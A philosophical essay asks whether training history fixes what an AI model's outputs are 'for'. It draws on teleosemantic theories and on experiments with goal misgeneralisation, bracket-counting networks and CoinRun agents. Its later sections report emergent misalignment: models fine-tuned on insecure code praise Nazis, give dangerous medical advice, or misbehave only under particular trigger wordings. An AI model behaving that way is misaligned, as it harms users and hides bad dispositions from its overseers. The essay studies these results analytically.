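The other objection is that the conditions become absurdly specific. Hall pointed out in 1990 that a frog gains nothing from a fly that carries an infection, or from one with a crow standing nearby. Neander argued that Millikan's theory would then make the signal mean something like "food that isn't infected, with no crow about". Millikan replies that a signal can mean this only if the frog's visual system has the function of producing signals that match something that specific. The system would have to be sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, and no such signs reach the frog's eyes.

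Martínez thinks this reply relies on too strict an idea of information. He discusses the male hoverfly, which chases passing females and can't tell whether they are fertile. Suppose that 1,000 small things fly past, including 100 females, of which 80 are fertile. The male's detector fires at 90 of the females, 72 of them fertile, and at 90 other things. When it fires, the chance that a fertile female is passing rises from 8% to 40%. On the account of information Martínez uses, the detector carries information about fertile females as long as this rise isn't a coincidence. Millikan's test is restricted to females, and among them the chance of fertility is 80% whether the detector fires or not. Martínez sees no principled reason for that restriction. When Millikan argues that the detector carries information about hoverflies, she compares them with other small particles, and the same comparison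 would show that it carries information about fertile females.

They disagree about what signals mean, so the next section returns to the frog. But a related problem affects Normal conditions themselves. We could keep adding conditions that the classifier needed to succeed, such as that no thumb covered the lens and the file wasn't corrupt. If we ended with "and the label matched the answer", the classifier could never fail while all its Normal conditions were present. Millikan's definition limits the list by requiring as little detail as possible, but it also requires a deduction without gaps, which adds conditions. I don't think we can work out from the definition exactly where to stop. Still, neither a short list nor a long one would include the 200 photographs that the classifier got wrong.

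### The environment of evolutionary adaptedness

Evolutionary psychologists have had a similar argument about the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", their term for the conditions to which a trait is adapted. *Sense and Nonsense* traces the idea to John Bowlby's work in 1969 and says that people generally took this environment to be the Pleistocene world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. That reading resembles the claim that a model's Normal conditions are its whole training distribution, because it includes everything about the period, whether or not it mattered to the trait's success.

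Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe the environment of evolutionary adaptedness as a "statistical composite" of the ancestral conditions that were relevant to an adaptation, not a place, a habitat or a period. The conditions are weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. The composite differs between adaptations, so the eye and language have different ones.

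Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a mechanism that discourages incest. People who spend their early childhood together tend to feel no sexual interest in each other later, and for our ancestors such companions were usually relatives. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and they too tended to avoid each other as partners. Tooby and Cosmides call this kind of change an environmental "mutation". A kibbutz differs from a Stone Age camp in many ways, but the difference that matters for this mechanism is that the children weren't related. The overall difference between a new environment and the old one may therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular disposition will work there.

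Tooby and Cosmides call the relevant regularities "invariances", though they needn't be constant. An invariance can be an average temperature together with the usual variation around it. This gives some support to the claim that the conditions are the whole training distribution, because frequencies can be part of what explains success. Suppose a classifier answers "benign" whenever a photograph is too blurred to read, and is right four times in five because four lesions in five are benign. That proportion helps explain why training kept this response. Other proportions in the data, such as the share of left arms, needn't be part of the explanation.

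For a trained model, the matching composite would weight each kind of case by how often it came up and how strongly it influenced training. This is close to the first claim, except that it gives no weight to cases that had no effect. It differs from the second claim because it includes failures that shaped the trait. Ancestral beavers that ignored a splash and died helped shape the habit of diving, but they don't figure in the Normal explanation of how a dive protects a beaver. The 100 benign photographs with rulers would also have a large weight in the composite, though the classifier failed on all of them.

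### Finding the cases that mattered

Engineers often still have the training data, whereas biologists have to reconstruct ancestral conditions. Researchers who study training-data attribution try to identify which examples are responsible for a particular output, which basically means working out how the output would change if one example had been left out of the training set. Testing this directly would require retraining the model once for every example, which is impractical for a large model.

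Even exact answers about the effect of removing single examples could mislead us. If we removed one malignant photograph with a ruler and retrained the ruler detector, its output for rulers would fall from 95% to 94.9975%. Adding up that change for all 1,900 such photographs suggests that removing them all would lower the output to about 90%. It would actually fall to zero, because every remaining photograph with a ruler shows a benign lesion. The examples together explain the whole disposition, even though removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

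Influence functions estimate the effect of a single example without retraining. The influence of a training example *a* on a test example *b* is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = ∇ℓ(*b*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*a*),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on an example and *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Without *H*, this just measures how far the two gradients point the same way. A high score means that learning from *a* should also reduce the loss on *b*.

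Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such scores identify the right examples. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. When only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the highest-scoring training sentences were among those left out of the second model's training text.

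In their largest model, the best method's results varied a lot. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the target pattern. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

Some of the apparent misses may be part of the real explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that a model could learn something relevant to "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". For facts in the model they trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that one method ranked highest mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Removing the text that supported the facts lowered that model's accuracy by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. It also improved some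 answers. For example, removing text about Warsaw could stop the model from ranking it above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. These results suggest that a model's success with one fact can depend on sentences about others, which makes it hard to say which cases explain that success.

The researchers studied small models of a single design and trained them from only one random seed, though influence scores are known to vary between runs. They also chose patterns that seemed likely to depend on particular sentences, so a broader ability might be harder to trace. Influence functions may also be less reliable on larger networks, since *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them unstable and inaccurate there. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that influence estimates for language models can poorly predict the effect of removing or reweighting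 training examples.

The choice of method matters too. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and found little agreement between methods of different kinds. Some of this disagreement is expected, because some of the methods only measure how many words two texts share, which is very different from measuring the effect of removing an example. But even among methods of the same kind, there was only moderate agreement about which examples mattered most.

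Better methods would still give us only a list of cases. A Normal explanation also has to identify which of the conditions those cases shared explain the success. Suppose the clinic's staff had circled worrying lesions in purple ink as well as laying a ruler beside them. Even with a perfect list of the photographs behind the classifier's success, those photographs would show both ink and rulers. To find out which the classifier relied on, an engineer would have to paint the rulers out of the photographs and run it again.

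## Whether training sets a standard for inputs never seen

On people's phones, the skin-lesion classifier labelled 200 malignant lesions "benign", and we would naturally call those labels failures. None of the photographs was in the training set, so they had no effect on the classifier's weights. If training history sets the standard for success, it has to do so even for cases that were never part of training. This looks difficult because many rules fit any finite list of cases but give different answers for cases that aren't on the list.

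### Matching whatever is there

A chameleon may sit on a leaf with a pattern that no chameleon has ever matched, and yet there is a colour that its skin is supposed to turn. Millikan's explanation is that the mechanism that rearranges its pigments doesn't have the job of producing any particular colour. Its job is to produce a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. (Real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, but philosophers usually keep to camouflage.)

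Millikan calls this a relational proper function and the leaf its adaptor. On a leaf with green and brown blotches, the mechanism gains the adapted proper function of producing green and brown blotches. The blotches then derive from the mechanism the function of hiding the chameleon from predators. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, points out that they can have this function even if no chameleon has ever looked like that. The Normal explanation is also general, since it explains how the mechanism makes skin match surfaces, not how it makes green and brown blotches.

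Suppose someone puts the chameleon on a pink towel, and its skin can produce only greens and browns. The mechanism still has the function of matching the towel, because past chameleons survived by matching what they sat on. But to explain how they matched those surfaces, we would have to mention that the surfaces were green or brown. The mechanism therefore has the function of turning the skin pink but lacks a Normal condition for doing so, which means a standard can apply in new circumstances even where nobody should expect success.

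Honeybee dances have relational functions as well. In a simplified version of the rule that Millikan gives, a bee should dance at 10° to the vertical if and only if there is nectar 10° to one side of the line from the hive to the sun. If a bee finds nectar at 37°, in a meadow that no bee has visited before, it should dance at 37°. Past successful dances had this relation between angles in common, so it doesn't matter whether any of them was at 37°.

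Some critics suspect that Millikan added adapted and derived functions just to rescue her theory from new cases. Garson calls them "cumbersome tactics" and thinks they explain too little. A bee can produce new messages by varying the angle, length, time and place of its dance, but no such variation will produce a message about communism. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that this is a limitation of bee dances, not of relational functions. A camera also has a relational function, since it is supposed to record whatever is in front of it, including things nobody had thought of when it was made. Roloff suggests that the mechanisms by which people form concepts are similarly flexible and could produce a concept of democracy in someone who had just come across a democracy.

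Roloff also denies that adapted functions add anything to the theory. To say that the chameleon's mechanism is now for producing green and brown blotches is only to say that it is for matching surfaces and that the chameleon is on a green and brown leaf. Anyone who accepts relational functions already accepts this. But the mechanism must already have a function of its own, because something without a function can't give a function to what it produces.

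Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a limerick about a tortoise called Gladys, presumably a new request. If training with human feedback stabilised a disposition to follow prompts, the model has a relational function, and the prompt is its adaptor. Its adapted function, for this prompt, is to write a limerick about Gladys. The limerick's own function derives from the effects such replies are supposed to have, such as amusing the person who asked. If the model writes a sonnet about a hare instead, it fails by a standard that comes from its training, even though Gladys was never mentioned there.

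A bad limerick can still have the function of amusing someone. On Millikan's definition, which Roloff defends, a product has its derived function as long as it was produced in a way that "approximates (in some undefined degree)" to the Normal way. This allows for malformed products but leaves the boundary vague. If a hardware fault makes the model print random characters, it is unclear whether they count as a very bad limerick or do not count as a limerick.

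A derived standard may also be a bad one. Rats that fall ill after eating something avoid its taste afterwards. Millikan says that a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness. Similarly, if a user mistakenly tells a chatbot that her guests are vegetarians, the chatbot's adapted function is to suggest a menu without meat, whatever the guests would have liked.

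These examples assume that we know which relation the past successes shared. For a model with only pre-training, the relation might be that the reply is a probable continuation of the text. If the text looks like a list of exercises for a poetry class, the most probable continuation of a request for a limerick might be another request. This relation sets a different standard for a new prompt, so we still need to know how the history fixes one relation rather than another.

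### The hoverfly and the quoverfly

Millikan's 1990 paper takes up a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in the work of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has added many pairs of numbers, all below 57, and now has to add 68 and 57. We would say the right answer is 125. But her past answers also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", under which *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Something must make it true that she meant plus rather than quus. Kripke argues that it can't be her dispositions, because people are disposed to make mistakes and some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

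Millikan approaches the puzzle through an insect. A male hoverfly hovers in one place and darts after any female that flies past. He doesn't follow her, but flies in a straight line to intercept her. Females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, so the direction he needs depends only on the image in his eye. If the image is θ degrees off centre and moves at ω degrees per second, he should turn by

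θ − ω/10 ± 180°.

For an image that is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male hoverfly should turn by 130°. The biologists Collett and Land found that males follow this rule whether they see a female, a dried pea or a flying block of wood. A male can have the purpose of turning by 130° even if no hoverfly has ever been in exactly that position.

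Suppose that no male has ever seen a female whose image crossed his eye at between 500° and 510° per second. Then every successful encounter in the past also fits the "quoverfly rule", which is to turn by the usual amount except at those speeds, when the male should do nothing. Millikan argues that male hoverflies don't have the purpose of following the quoverfly rule. Their ancestors caught females because they made the right turns, and the exception contributed nothing. We can explain their successes just as well without it. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the lining, and it doesn't help to add that the coat is red.

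A Normal explanation should contain no more detail than it needs, so it should be restricted to the cases that happened to come up only if that restriction is needed to explain the success. Otherwise, the standard extends to new cases.

Millikan also considers a case where the males have a blind spot at those speeds, so that the quoverfly rule describes exactly what every healthy male does. She says their purpose would still be to turn, because sitting still never helped an ancestor breed. If she is right, an answer can still be wrong when every copy of a model gives it, even on a kind of question that training never covered.

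Millikan's argument gives a standard for new inputs only if something general explains a model's success on old ones. Suppose engineers train a network on sums of numbers from 0 to 56, and it then answers 5 when given Kripke's sum, 68 + 57. If it got its training sums right by a general method, such as adding digits and carrying, then it succeeded by adding, and it has now added wrongly. But if it memorised the answers to all 3,249 pairs, only those stored answers explain its successes, and none of them is for 68 + 57. The engineers may have meant it to add, but its own history wouldn't make 125 the right answer.

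Millikan also admits that she assumes, without trying to prove it, that some properties are natural and others artificial. Her argument treats the quoverfly rule as the ordinary rule with a complication added, but we could invent a vocabulary in which the quoverfly rule was the simple one. Nelson Goodman did something similar with colours. In one version, an object is "grue" if somebody first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Most people will probably grant Millikan that grue is artificial, but then her argument excludes only artificial rivals. Being malignant and being next to a ruler are both ordinary properties, so the argument doesn't rule out either one.

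### What the signal tracked during learning

The clinic's photographs included 100 malignant lesions without rulers and 100 benign ones with rulers. Suppose the engineers had left out those 200, so that in the remaining 9,800 photographs every malignant lesion had a ruler beside it and no benign one did. Detecting malignancy and detecting rulers would then be competing candidates for the classifier's purpose, because a classifier with either purpose would have succeeded in every training case.

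In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a way to choose between rivals. He argued that a signal's meaning depends on the information it carried while the learner was learning to use it. If a teacher shows a child robins and corrects her until she says "robin" only when there is one, her word comes to carry the information that a robin is there. The meaning stays fixed after the lessons, so if she then calls a chaffinch "robin", she has made a mistake.

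For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal and certain background conditions, is 1. In the original 10,000 photographs, the ruler detector answered "malignant" 2,000 times, and 1,900 of those lesions were malignant. Given that answer, the probability of malignancy was 0.95 and the probability of a ruler was 1, so the answer carried the information that a ruler was present but not that the lesion was malignant. In the 9,800 photographs, both probabilities are 1, so the learning period doesn't determine which of the two the answer is about.

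Dretske's proposal suits models better than it suits children in one respect, because engineers usually know when they stopped changing a model's weights, while it is hard to say when a child has finished learning a word. But the proposal seems to rule out errors during learning, when models make most of theirs.

Jerry Fodor thought that Dretske's learning period didn't help anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits his 1984 essay *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* with the best-known version of the disjunction problem. If several kinds of thing can cause a signal, it is hard to say why the signal means one of them and not "this or that". Suppose the child saw only robins during the lessons, but would have said "robin" if a chaffinch had turned up. Fodor argued that information depends on what would produce the signal as well as on what did, so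 even during the lessons her word carried only the information that there was a robin or a chaffinch. She therefore isn't mistaken when she later uses it for a chaffinch.

The same objection applies to the classifier that detects rulers. If someone at the clinic had stuck a strip of white tape with black marks beside a lesion, the classifier would have answered "malignant". That answer must then have meant "ruler or marked tape", plus anything else that could have triggered it, so the classifier could never be wrong.

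Dretske could reply that the clinic didn't use tape like that, and that this was a background condition. But the staff's habit of putting rulers next to worrying lesions could be a background condition too, and if we hold it fixed, the answer carries information about malignancy. We need a reason to include one fact about the clinic and leave out the other, and the learning period doesn't give us one.

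### Magnets, flies and snorf

By 1986 Dretske was suggesting that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the example that made him doubt this was enough. Some ocean bacteria that avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen, this looks like an error. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they have indicated it correctly. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

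Giving the bacteria a second way to find the mud, such as sensing dim light, wouldn't help, because their signal could then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske responded that a creature's signal has a definite meaning only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that there is never a complete list of cues.

A classifier with fixed weights can't learn new ways to detect malignancy. If engineers kept retraining it on new photographs and the rulers disappeared from them, it might learn to use the colour of the lesions instead. That would be some reason to think that malignancy had been its target from the start. But the new photographs would also have labels, so the classifier would be learning new ways to match the labels too.

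Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. In his example, all the flies in a frog's pond are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at one always snaps at the other, so both descriptions fit its past successes equally well. Neander showed that the problem doesn't depend on this perfect coincidence. Frogs kept their way of detecting prey because it responded to small, dark, moving things and this brought them food. Selection favoured the whole sequence, so it isn't clear which part of it the frog's signal is about.

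Millikan answers by looking at the part of the frog that uses the signal and asking what explains the benefit. The signal makes the frog's tongue shoot out, and this helped past frogs because the thing in front of them was food, not because it was dark and moving. The signal therefore means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a similar account of an alarm call that makes vervet monkeys look up. Looking up helps a monkey only if there is an eagle, so in his view the call means "eagle", whatever else may set it off.

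Neander looks instead at what selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to. In her sense, a system responds to something if that thing causes it to do something else. Leaving aside a further requirement about similarity, she holds that a sensory signal R represents C if two things are true:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

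The second condition is needed because the frog's eye also responds to the light that a fly reflects. Responding to light benefited frogs because it let them respond to flies, so the signal is about the thing in front of the frog rather than the light. The first condition rules out food as what the signal is about, because a fly's nutritional value has no effect on the frog's eye, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. For Neander, then, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, while a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand has not.

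Neander thinks scientists need this kind of content to explain vision, because they generally assume that the eye and brain represent visible features before anything that lies behind them. Millikan's account has the advantage of explaining why the response was worth having.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, sharpen the disagreement. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. Those kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spread only because it got them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. On Millikan's theory, it represents a place without snorf, although today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

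Pietroski finds Millikan's result incredible. If we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, he says, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts the result and says we shouldn't confuse what a state represents with what causes it. She asks how else a tortoise could think there was food in some direction, since nobody can see nourishment. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red, though a critic could answer that wanting to see red is reason enough.

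Millikan can agree that the kimu would walk towards the flag, so that example doesn't settle the matter. Likewise, if we put a ruler beside a harmless mole and the classifier answered "malignant", we would learn that it responds to rulers, but we would still have to decide whether that is its function.

### Malignancy, ruler or label

Neither Millikan nor Neander discusses a classifier like this one, so we have to work out what their theories imply. In the 9,800 photographs, three things could be what the answer "malignant" is supposed to match: a malignant lesion, a ruler, or the label someone at the clinic gave the photograph.

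Neander's theory excludes the label. The classifier receives only the photograph, and the training program uses the label afterwards to calculate the loss. The label doesn't affect the answer on that occasion, so training can't have favoured the classifier for responding to it. The ruler does cause the answer, as a fly's darkness and movement cause the frog's signal.

But malignancy differs somewhat from the food value of a fly, because it was one of the causes of the classifier's answer. Being nutritious doesn't make a fly dark. At the clinic, though, malignancy made lesions look worrying, so staff laid rulers beside them, and the rulers made the classifier answer "malignant". We could say that training favoured responding to rulers because this was a means of responding to malignancy, just as selection favoured responding to light because this was a means of responding to flies. Neander's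 second condition would then favour malignancy over the ruler.

This depends on why the rulers were there. Suppose instead that the clinic sent its older patients to a room with a ruler fixed to the wall, and that older patients had more malignant lesions. Rulers and malignancy would still be correlated, but neither would cause the other. On Neander's theory, the classifier's answer would then be about rulers. It seems odd for a classifier's purpose to depend on why the rulers were there, when the pictures it learned from might be exactly the same in both cases.

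The philosopher Todd Ganson makes a related objection about vision. People judge distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it, and Ganson argues that Neander can't explain how we see distance in such cases.

On Millikan's theory, function depends on what explained the benefit. A disposition lasted in training if it kept the loss low, and the loss was low when the answer matched the label. If the staff had labelled a malignant lesion "benign", the answer "malignant" would have raised the loss. The label therefore plays roughly the same role for the classifier as food does for the frog. If we consider only the training, the classifier's function seems to be to agree with labels. Roloff explains that a less immediate Normal explanation can also mention how the conditions for success usually came about. Here, that explanation would include malignancy as the reason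 lesions were labelled as they were. The ruler isn't a candidate on this theory, since it neither lowered the loss nor caused the label.

Labels are an awkward standard for new inputs because the photographs on people's phones don't have them. Either the classifier has nothing to agree with, like a sperm with no ovum in reach, or it should give the label that the clinic's staff would have given. On the second reading, repeating the staff's regular mistakes would count as success.

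Relational functions offer a way to set a standard for inputs never seen in training. Engineers copy gradient descent from one project to the next largely because it produces models that do well on inputs outside the training set. They already have the labels for the training set, so a method that only reproduced those would be little use. Gradient descent therefore plausibly has the relational function of taking labelled examples and producing a model that sorts new cases as the labels sort the old ones. The labelled photographs are the adaptor, as the leaf is for the chameleon. The classifier's derived function then covers new photographs, including ones not yet taken.

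This is a good reason to think that training can set a standard for new inputs, but it doesn't tell us which standard. In the 9,800 photographs, the labels match both whether the lesion is malignant and whether there is a ruler. We can exclude the ruler by considering how the labels were made. The staff would have labelled a malignant lesion "malignant" even without a ruler, and would not have labelled a benign one "malignant" just because a ruler was there. But the standard could still be agreement with the staff's opinion, which is what the labels directly record.

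Papineau has a test that might show whether the classifier's function was to detect malignancy or to match the label. The heart pumps blood and helps to circulate oxygen, but he says its specific function is to pump blood, because a lack of oxygen in the blood may be the fault of the lungs. A low loss likewise depended on both the classifier and the staff who labelled the lesions. If a doctor mislabelled a malignant lesion and the classifier answered "malignant", the loss rose, but we would blame the doctor. This suggests that the classifier's job was to detect malignancy, and that agreement with the label was a further result that also depended on the doctor labelling the lesion correctly.

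The test works for the heart because we know from biology how the body divides into parts with different jobs. In training, every label counts as correct, and nothing in the calculations blames the doctor. We blame her because the engineers wanted the labels to record malignancy. If we use that fact, we rely on the engineers' intentions as well as the training history.

So neither theory removes the indeterminacy. Neander's theory excludes the label but does not clearly decide between the ruler and malignancy, while Millikan's excludes the ruler but does not clearly decide between malignancy and the label. Both leave malignancy as a candidate, but that isn't enough to settle on it, because they do so for different reasons and accepting either theory means rejecting the other's way of deciding.

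Some philosophers would accept the indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett thinks it does no harm, and Bergman argues that in the frog's case it is mild, comparable to vagueness. It is easy to accept for a frog because in most ponds the things it snaps at are usually food, so whether it got something right rarely depends on which reading we choose. The choice matters far more for the classifier, which made 200 mistakes on the phones under one reading and none under another.

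## What experiments with ambiguous training show

The example of 9,800 photographs with a ruler beside every malignant lesion and no benign one is invented, but researchers have built many real cases like it. They train a model on data that suit two purposes equally well, then test it where the purposes call for different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines an agent's training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal for both on every training distribution. Even a perfect training score then doesn't show which objective the agent will pursue elsewhere.

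### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and getting to the end of the level took the same moves. The researchers then put the coin in random places, without changing the agents or the reward. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

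Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in new situations but seems to pursue a different objective from the one that earned rewards in training.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it often, because the coin may be in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

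Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it had been in a random place in just 2% of their training levels. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. The reward was the same in all these experiments, and the researchers varied only where the coin could be during training.

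### What the agent does and what it is for

These experiments show which dispositions training produced, but they don't by themselves show what purpose the agent has, because a thing can have a function that it isn't disposed to perform. A heart that only quivers, for example, still has the function of pumping blood, and we would get that function wrong if we inferred it from what the heart does. Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's "behavioral objective", the reward it appears to be maximising, from what it does in the test.

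Millikan and Neander could accept all the results and still disagree about the agent's purpose. Running to the right succeeded in training because the coin was there. On Millikan's theory, the agent's purpose therefore seems to be to get the coin, and a coin at the right-hand end is a Normal condition for running there. On Neander's theory, the purpose depends on what training favoured the agent for responding to. Langosco and colleagues have some evidence about this from their agents' "critic", the part that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If the rest of the agent was equally insensitive to coins, its purpose on Neander's theory would concern the end of the level, and it would have succeeded when it ran past the coin.

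### Colour, shape and order

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They say this is goal misgeneralisation "if" the agent was meant to collect lines. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour over shape, or shape over colour.

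Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice with 108 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that contained nothing else to collect. Most then trained again on another object, or occasionally on the same one. The researchers varied the objects and their order but kept the mazes, learning method and reward size the same. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs.

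The agents might have behaved erratically, since training had never made them choose. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))</sup>).

If object A scores 1 more than object B, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent.

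Shape tended to matter more than colour, although the agent that preferred the yellow gem chose by colour. Ambiguous training may therefore lead to a definite preference, but we can't tell which one from the ambiguity alone.

Preferences from the first stage also tended to last through the second. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. For example, training on red crosses and then red rings might produce a different agent from training on red rings and then red crosses, even though both orders contain the same cases. This is good evidence that the frequencies in the training data don't determine an agent's dispositions. It is weaker evidence about purposes, because both agents would have earned rewards for reaching both objects.

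### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small networks to answer "true" or "false" to strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules. On the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. On the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. Both rules make `(())` true and `(()` false. The researchers left out of training strings like `)(`, which are true on the counting rule but false on the nesting rule.

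All 270 networks learned from the same million strings and reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers varied the number of layers, some other settings, the random starting weights and the order of the strings. When they tested the networks on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, most followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, and even the starting weights affected which one they learned.

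On these strings, Li and colleagues define accuracy by the nesting rule, so a network that uses the counting rule scores close to 0%. They could equally have used the counting rule to define accuracy, and the same network would have scored close to 100%. In the lesion case, we could at least ask why the clinic's staff had labelled a photograph as they did. Here, the labels give us no reason to prefer either rule, unless we also consider how the researchers generated the strings. If a network's function is to respond to whatever it learned to respond to, networks trained on the same data can have different functions. If its function is only to match the labels, they may all have the same function, but that function doesn't determine how they should classify )(.

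The experiment also shows why it is hard to infer a part's function from its effects. The networks were transformers, which contain attention heads that control how much each symbol influences later processing. Some heads kept track of nesting and were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. But when the researchers made attention uniform throughout each network, those with one kind of nesting-tracking head got better at following the rule on the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads either are a side effect of learning to nest or malfunction on the unfamiliar strings. The measured effect is the same in both cases, but saying that the heads malfunction assumes that they have a function.

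### The same code for different reasons

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn about them. Some of the models then praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other subjects. The training answers were consistent with both a habit of writing insecure code and a broader habit of harming the user.

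For comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The resulting models did not seem to become broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this again with seven training runs of GPT-4.1. They asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each and had other models judge the answers. Almost no answers were misaligned when the questions were asked normally, but the average share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1% when the researchers added wording about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

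Mixing in harmless training data could also hide the behaviour without removing it. After fine-tuning on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was also instructed to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%.

These results show that training on the same answers can produce different dispositions, depending on the requests paired with them. It is less clear that training gave any model the purpose of being malicious. The fine-tuning reinforced insecure code, and none of its examples praised Nazis. If a general tendency to do harm helped a model produce the code, training may have kept the tendency for that reason, and the model's praise of Nazis may be a by-product, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping blood. Dubiński and colleagues mention the idea that such training makes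 the model's whole assistant character malicious, but even if it does, we still wouldn't know which of the character's effects led training to keep it.

What a model learned before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules on one data set, but found no strong examples of a model that fitted the data equally well and was less misaligned. So we shouldn't expect the insecure code alone to explain the wider misbehaviour.

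### Training with an instruction to misbehave

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used changes in wording to control what a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version they changed the examples by adding only the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each one. When they tested the model on other subjects without the instruction, it answered in English, often in capitals. When they trained it with an instruction to capitalise instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

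Tan and colleagues think that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the model changes less during training. This fits how the loss works, since an example changes a model less if the model already gave the example's answer a high probability.

The same method greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code. During training, the researchers told the model that it was malicious, or that its code often contained subtle errors. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so adding text wasn't enough by itself.

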